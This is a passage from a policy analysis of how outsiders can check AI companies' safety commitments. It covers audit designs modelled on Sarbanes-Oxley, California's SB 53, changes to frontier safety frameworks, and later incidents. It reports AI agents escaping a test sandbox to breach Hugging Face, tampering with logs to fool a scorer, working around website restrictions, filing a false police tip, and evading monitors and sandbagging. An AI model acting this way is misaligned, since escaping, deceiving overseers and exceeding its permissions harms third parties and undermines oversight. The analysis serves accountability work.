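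These limits make securities law a poor substitute for an AI safety law. But a legislature could copy its methods and treat a fact as material if a reasonable regulator, customer or member of the public, rather than a reasonable investor, would consider it important in judging the danger from a model. The most useful method to copy may be the one American law uses to check companies' internal controls.

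### How Sarbanes-Oxley checks private controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Two of its sections, 302 and 404, create a chain of checks on listed companies:

1. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. Another section makes a knowingly false certification a crime.
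2. Once a year, managers assess whether the controls over financial reporting work, using a recognized public framework.
3. At larger companies, an outside auditor tests the controls and reaches its own conclusion.
4. The company publishes both conclusions and describes any material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts.

Nearly all companies use the framework from COSO, a committee of five private associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The framework has 17 principles in five groups: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. One principle is that the company considers how fraud could occur. COSO doesn't list the controls a company needs, so each company designs its own.

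Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. The auditor could check 25 such payments for both approvals. If several were missing, the auditor would work out how large an error could result and whether another control would catch it. The public would see only whether the controls as a whole were effective and, if not, why. The payment limit, the managers' names and the rest of the control list would stay private.

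The SEC has exempted newly listed companies from the section 404 checks in their first annual report. On that timetable, Anthropic and SpaceX would first have to include them in early 2028. The checks would cover financial controls, not safety controls.

### The same design for AI safety

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, suggests treating system cards like financial statements. The equivalents of financial controls would be the measures a company uses for safety, for security and for tracking its computing power. The rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley design could carry over as follows:

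| In accounting | For AI safety | Would the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published accounts | System cards and risk reports | Yes |
| Two approvals for large payments | A biology filter on every conversation | No |
| Certification by the chief executive and chief financial officer | Certification by the chief executive and the head of safety | Yes |
| COSO's framework | A public framework for safety controls | Yes, once someone writes it |
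| Auditor's opinion on the controls | Auditor's opinion on the controls | Yes |
| Description of any material weakness | Description of any serious failure | Yes, without details that help attackers |

Such an audit could have caught a failure at Anthropic, whose biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. An auditor would have listed every way people reach the model, sampled conversations from each, and checked the logs for the classifiers' decisions, finding none for the contractors' conversations. Anthropic could then have reported that its filters had missed one group of users, without revealing how the filters worked.

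An AI version of section 404 should require audits that cover the whole year. Under section 404, accountants judge controls as they stand at the end of the financial year, so a company that fixes a weakness in November can still report in December that its controls are effective. This makes sense for annual accounts, which the company can correct before publication, but less sense for a model's filter, because someone could have used the model to plan an attack in March, before the fix.

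Deciding what the controls should achieve is harder. COSO's framework is mostly a process standard, but separate accounting rules define what correct accounts look like. AI companies have no equivalent of those rules.

An audit could start by checking only that a company's safety reports are accurate. The auditor would confirm that the company ran the tests it described, reported the awkward results and kept its safeguards on. This does not require agreement on how dangerous a model may be. But an accurate report can describe a dangerous product, and a company's reporting controls can work well while its business is in danger. In February 2023, KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company a clean opinion on its accounts and its controls over financial reporting. The bank failed 14 days later. The accounts had disclosed the large losses on its bonds.

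The White House accord and Illinois's audit rules already contain parts of this design. Rules modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would also make executives personally accountable for the reports and add a public framework that the company didn't write.

### What supporters say about the weaknesses

Supporters of the analogy accept that financial auditing has often failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it a source of cautionary tales as well as inspiration. Auditors still depend on their clients for income, and government-backed inspections of audit firms have repeatedly found box-checking that could miss larger problems. Even so, the paper argues that AI auditors can borrow accounting's mature concepts instead of inventing their own. This is persuasive for ideas such as material weakness and auditor independence, but accounting doesn't provide the missing safety thresholds.

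An article in Fortune (2026) argues for outside verification even if AI companies know their models best. Listed companies know their own accounts best too, but they don't decide whether those accounts deserve a clean audit. The article supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which licensed verification organizations would judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The bill goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley because the verifiers would assess the danger itself as well as the reports about it.

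LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the main objection to the bill, which is that the largest developers would hire these organizations themselves. Listed companies also choose and pay their auditors. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. In response, Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which gave independent directors the choice of auditor, banned auditors from selling their clients many other services, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. An AI law could copy all three measures.

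AI companies would also need time to prepare. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports little evidence that independent checks at these companies extend beyond narrow technical claims to the organization's controls or its compliance with its safety framework. An auditor today might find that a company had good safeguards but few records showing that staff had applied them consistently. Section 404 forced many listed companies to write down and test controls they had left informal, and a similar rule for AI safety would probably have the same effect before any auditor signed an opinion.

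## What can outsiders check from published documents?

The first compulsory safety audits begin in Illinois in 2028. Until then, most outsiders have to rely on what AI companies publish and on the models they release. That is enough to catch a company breaking a specific promise if the company put the promise in writing and published the fact that contradicts it.

An outsider can check a promise in four steps:

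1. Find a definite commitment in the company's framework, such as a test score above which it won't release a model.
2. Find the version that applied on the model's release date.
3. Compare the commitment with the model's system card.
4. Test the released model, if the commitment concerns something the public can measure.

The second step is often the hardest. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment. Anthropic makes this fairly easy. Its policy page lists the dated versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with summaries of the changes and marked-up comparisons for some versions (Anthropic, 2026).

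Dated versions of a document can reveal small but important edits. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The standard is part of the protections Anthropic uses for models that could help someone make a known biological weapon. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks. That may be right, but readers can see the timing of the change only by comparing versions.

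### Which document does the law cover?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, so an outsider first has to find out which one applies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53's requirements. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond or differ from the law.

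OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework to manage the risks it considers most serious.

| Document | Role | Risks covered | Specific safeguards for each threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Voluntary policy | Biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Yes, as plans |
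| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (published December 2025) | SB 53 framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | No binding ones, according to Gallagher |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Company policy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | SB 53 framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No |

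The companies therefore see SB 53's duty to follow a published framework as covering their compliance documents. California could argue that it also covers their older policies, because the law defines a framework by its contents, not its title.

Companies have sensible reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI's governance framework uses SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm, while its Preparedness Framework is about much larger disasters. Anthropic's voluntary policy mainly addresses existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. A single binding document would also discourage companies from setting ambitious goals, since California could fine them for missing goals that no law had required them to set.

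But the split leaves the most specific promises where the law may not apply. The governance framework's Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold almost word for word, but it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, while the Preparedness Framework lists particular ones. Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's compliance framework, which she finds much thinner than the company's voluntary policy.

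Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside compliance review in its voluntary policy. Unless the compliance framework repeats that promise, Anthropic could probably skip a year without breaking SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements would still prohibit it from falsely claiming to have done the review.

### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Anthropic's biggest change to its safety rules was also in the voluntary policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, explains that under the original policy Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February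 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic thinks companies would probably need security close to level 4 of RAND's five levels. Its own plan for such models is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, without promising level 4.

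Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a tester who found a dangerous ability could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

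Anthropic's new policy still includes some promises to delay if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether either condition applied, because both depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. The policy also added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

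Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies. The old text wasn't quite unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic now describes the old policy as applying regardless of what other developers did, so the critics seem right that the change was a major retreat.

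The retreat may have made Anthropic more candid about its models. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Admitting this would have hurt the company far more if it had required a pause. The disclosure is weak evidence for Karnofsky's argument, though, because Anthropic was selling shares at the time and securities law gave it a separate reason to be candid.

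A reader also needs the right version of the policy to understand that disclosure, because Anthropic had reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July text makes clear that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite.

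### GPT-5.3-Codex and its missing safeguards

Four disputes show what outsiders can establish by comparing companies' safety frameworks with their model releases. The Midas Project has pursued all four. It campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies, so its accusations need checking against the companies' own documents.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Gallagher points out that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report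 that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

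Outsiders can settle part of this dispute because the classification, the framework and the safety report are all public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Even if OpenAI always meant the safeguards to be conditional, it didn't clarify this until it released the model, so earlier readers of the framework couldn't have known. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI relied partly on its own staff's judgment.

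The release of a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, that September didn't resolve the disagreement, because Astra would need safeguards under either reading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required them even for internal use, given both Astra's cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside users have it use tools.

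A similar charge would now be harder to bring under SB 53. The Midas Project relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in February, when OpenAI hadn't yet published its governance framework. The governance framework has no rule linking cyber ability to safeguards against misalignment.

### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't assigned any of the governance framework's risk tiers in its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The most serious gap concerned loss of control, which isn't a category in the Preparedness Framework. Readers had good reason to ask about this risk because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in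 July.

The framework only partly supports the charge. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. Forlini says OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't list safeguards by tier. OpenAI also doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

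Other passages help the Midas Project's case. OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also commits to recording the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A court would have to decide whether a system card that never mentions the tiers is an adequate summary of that assessment.

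Readers can work out the missing tier for cyberattacks. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description closely matches Tier 3 of the governance framework.

Readers can't do the same for loss of control. Tier 2 covers a model that can "reliably evade detection" under a variety of monitoring methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when testers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. These findings could place Astra in Tier 2, although evading monitors "sometimes" falls short of doing so "reliably". OpenAI doesn't state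 in the card which tier it chose, or whether it chose one.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices align with the law. This response doesn't explain the missing tiers. By September 29, OpenAI had listed six changes to the Astra card, and none added a tier. It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law, but outsiders can't see how it applied its governance framework.

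### Google's updated Deep Think

Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations.

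Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

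The inference is plausible, but it rests mainly on the timing. The two ARC-AGI-2 scores aren't strong evidence of a new model because one comes from a mode that uses extra computing power on each question and the other from a standard model. Testing the public product wouldn't show whether the model is new either, since users see Deep Think's answers but not which model produced them.

Google could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the dates and results of its additional evaluations. If it completed them before launch, it probably kept its commitment to evaluate the update. The remaining complaint would be that it didn't show the results to the public.

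### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's case needs the least interpretation because its commitment was a number, the 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. The coding model that exceeded it, with 71.9%, was Grok Code Fast 1, and the evidence came from xAI's own model card. AI Lab Watch spotted the mismatch, and The Information covered it in Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by AI Lab Watch, quotes xAI's explanation. xAI considered the model less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could be misused, and expected people to use it for coding rather than as a general assistant. It therefore said the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns". xAI didn't directly acknowledge that it had exceeded its own limit.

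These reasons might justify a separate limit for coding models, but xAI would have needed to set one before the release. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a greater concern with coding agents because they can act on their own.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That doesn't say much about how dangerous the model is. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it toward a particular conclusion, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* considers only loosely related to whether it would pursue goals of its own. A model can also pass without being honest very often, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases but was honest in only 14%.

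SB 53 wasn't in force in August 2025, so xAI couldn't have violated it then. In its updated framework, dated December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) states that it complies with the law. If xAI now exceeded a limit in that framework, California could seek a penalty. The case would be easier to prove than either charge against OpenAI, because xAI's promises are much less open to dispute.

### Two indices that compare companies

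Two indices help readers who don't have time to compare every company's documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies using evidence on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its approach to existential safety.

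The index's graders had access to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the EU code. The code requires companies, among other things, to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. The index also draws on a Future of Life Institute survey of companies (2025), which covers topics such as protections for employees. The survey can reveal facts that a framework omits, but readers have to trust the companies' answers.

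Grades like these become outdated quickly. The December index used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, thirteen companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That edition changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop doesn't mean that every company disclosed less. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14.

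IBM scored more than twice as high as Anthropic on transparency, even though it had published no framework for severe risks by the Seoul deadline. This is a good reason not to treat transparency as a measure of safety planning.

### Which claims can documents settle?

Outsiders can use published documents to fully check only the simplest of the five kinds of safety claim that companies make, which is that a document contains a certain statement. Even this may require a saved copy. For example, OpenAI removed a chart from the Astra card on September 9 to reduce confusion. It disclosed the removal, but readers need the earlier version to examine the chart.

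Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company failed to publish something, but rarely whether it skipped an internal step. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The public learned about them because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the findings.

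Outsiders can't confirm a test result from documents alone either. OpenAI ran HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on Astra with the wrong configuration, published the incorrect scores, and corrected them 19 days later. Outsiders can rerun HealthBench because it is public, but only while OpenAI still offers the same model.

System cards are weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the company chooses which attacks to try and which to report. Outsiders can attack the released model themselves, but that can only prove that a safeguard fails.

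No document can establish that a company would stop when a model crossed a threshold, but past versions of its policy can show how long such promises last. For about two and a half years, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause. The company then withdrew the promise without having announced a pause under it.

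## What have incidents and employees revealed?

Accidents, and employees who talk about them, sometimes show whether a company's safeguards worked, which published documents rarely do. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, but the public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

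### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), on August 26 with a longer technical report. The table combines that account with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune (2026). "Agents" are copies of the models working on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
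| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and some agents had reached the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents were using the message board to move through the company's network; staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team | Agents had knocked out an internal system; the team closed the security gaps it knew about, and testing resumed |
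| July 16 | The public | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI | The agents were its own |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| August 5 | The public | The agents' behavior dated back to May |
| August 26 | The public | OpenAI staff had noticed signs in May and June |

OpenAI had the information it needed to act earlier, but that information didn't reach the right people. One team had seen an agent using the message board in May, but the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the board. The attack began on July 8. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

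On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI discovered its own role in the breach. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

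OpenAI released details of the incident in stages. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of an alert on July 19, but OpenAI didn't date the discovery or mention the signs from May and June. A week later, it added that its models had also got into four accounts on other services.

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in its August report that it had been unaware of the breach for about a week. Anonymous sources had therefore given the public an important fact a month before the company did.

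Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for most of what they know about the missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes (METR, 2026). The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

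### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt, and no known loss came close to $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the attack falls under the fourth kind, deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the attack against the three conditions for this kind: the model must deceive the developer, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

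When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions so that the test's automated scorer would accept their answers as legitimately obtained. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitoring system. California officials gave their view 16 days before this finding came out.

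SB 53's exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test measured hacking ability.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential for harm, and that this attack fell far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. The state's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious than Snow's short answer suggests.

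The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. On SB 53's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI would have had until August 4 to file the form, 15 days after connecting the attack to its own models. By then, anyone could have read more on the websites of OpenAI and Hugging Face. The form also has no question about whether the company had seen similar behavior before, although that turned out to be the most revealing question.

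Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Companies would also have to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, and agencies could demand more detail afterward. These changes seem right, because reports required only after a disaster would mostly give officials information they could get from the news.

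OpenAI asked California for a narrower change on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the signs from May and June, which mostly concerned OpenAI's own network.

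The request was awkward for OpenAI, which hadn't supported SB 53 until after Governor Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request anyway, because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. But it came in the last days of California's legislative session, which left little time to pass anything.

### Were the required safeguards in place?

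The attack also raised doubts about whether OpenAI was following its Preparedness Framework. Several experts quoted in Fortune in July think the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached that level.

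Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thinks a plain reading of the framework puts the models at Critical. But he acknowledges that the framework refers to exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind.

The experts also asked about the safeguards against deceptive models that had been disputed in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6, one of the models involved in the attack, at the "High" level that triggers those safeguards. OpenAI had earlier argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. That defense would be hard to repeat, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days.

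OpenAI did stop some work after the attack. It deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that was mainly responsible, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that training was still on hold in late August. This is some of the best evidence so far that an AI company will slow down when something goes wrong. But OpenAI acted after an attack that had embarrassed it worldwide, whereas in its framework it promises to halt when tests reveal the danger.

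On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They made three demands:

- preserve eleven categories of documents, including any internal complaints about the safeguards for testing
- protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity
- stop this type of hacking test until OpenAI can show that it can run one safely

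The attorneys general suggested that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, but cited no AI safety law. Their evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's statements and press reports, some of them based on anonymous sources. For example, they quoted a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Alabama followed up with a subpoena later in August.

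The demand to preserve documents may matter most in the long run. It means OpenAI cannot lawfully destroy evidence before anyone knows which documents are important. It also covers employees' warnings, which were not yet public.

### Incidents that surfaced late

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose within days that their models had also broken out of tests and into real systems. Until then, outsiders might have taken the companies' silence as a sign that their tests were secure. KQED points out that developers may have had incidents even if they haven't disclosed any, because no law requires them to tell the public.

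In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

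In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the problem, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report the false tip, and OpenAI's proposed amendment wouldn't have changed that, since the model didn't breach any security or reveal confidential information. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing something it could probably have kept secret. But the police should have heard about a false murder tip within days, and the delay suggests that Anthropic wasn't closely checking what its model did on other people's websites.

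Other incidents have taken even longer to come out. On September 4, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. In an older case, from early 2023, a human hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only from press reports in July 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

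An incident can prove that a safeguard failed, which system cards rarely do. But outsiders usually learn about an incident only if the victim notices, the company discloses it or someone leaks it. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect and reconstruct an unusual attack, but a small business might have noticed nothing or blamed an ordinary hacker. The known incidents therefore don't reliably show how often safeguards fail. Nor do they reliably show which company has the most failures, because a company that investigates itself thoroughly will have more to disclose.

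### The warnings inside OpenAI

The New York Times reported on September 29 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack (republished in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

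OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

The Times saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than an anonymous recollection. It is still incomplete, because employees at any large company raise many concerns, reporters tend to hear about the ones that came true, and readers can't see what else the executives knew or discussed. But the employees' worry was specific, and OpenAI's own report later showed that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

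The emails suggest that executives heard about a weakness and put the release schedule first. The incident alone couldn't show this, because an attack can also result from a danger that nobody foresaw. A published framework can describe how a company weighs safety against deadlines, but an outsider would need internal messages like these, or testimony from staff, to learn how it did so in practice.

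### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 has a separate chapter on whistleblowers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law protects reports to four kinds of recipient:

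- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem

A developer can't punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. In court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that an executive accused in a report doesn't receive it.

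The main gap is in the definition of a covered employee. An engineer who trains models and notices that one has reached the internet may not qualify, because managing severe risks isn't part of the job. Contractors and former employees don't clearly qualify either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

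California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected legal violations, including a company's failure to follow its published framework, which SB 53 makes illegal. The law gives little protection to employees who report dangerous but lawful conduct, and many of the most important warnings could be about such conduct.

SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press. If the two OpenAI employees were covered and reasonably believed that the poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk, the law protected their emails to superiors, but it didn't protect anyone for speaking to The New York Times, which is how the public learned of the warnings.

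Reports that employees make through the protected routes mostly stay private. The attorney general can share them with the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary with no names. The summary could show whether employees use the system, but probably not which company they are worried about.

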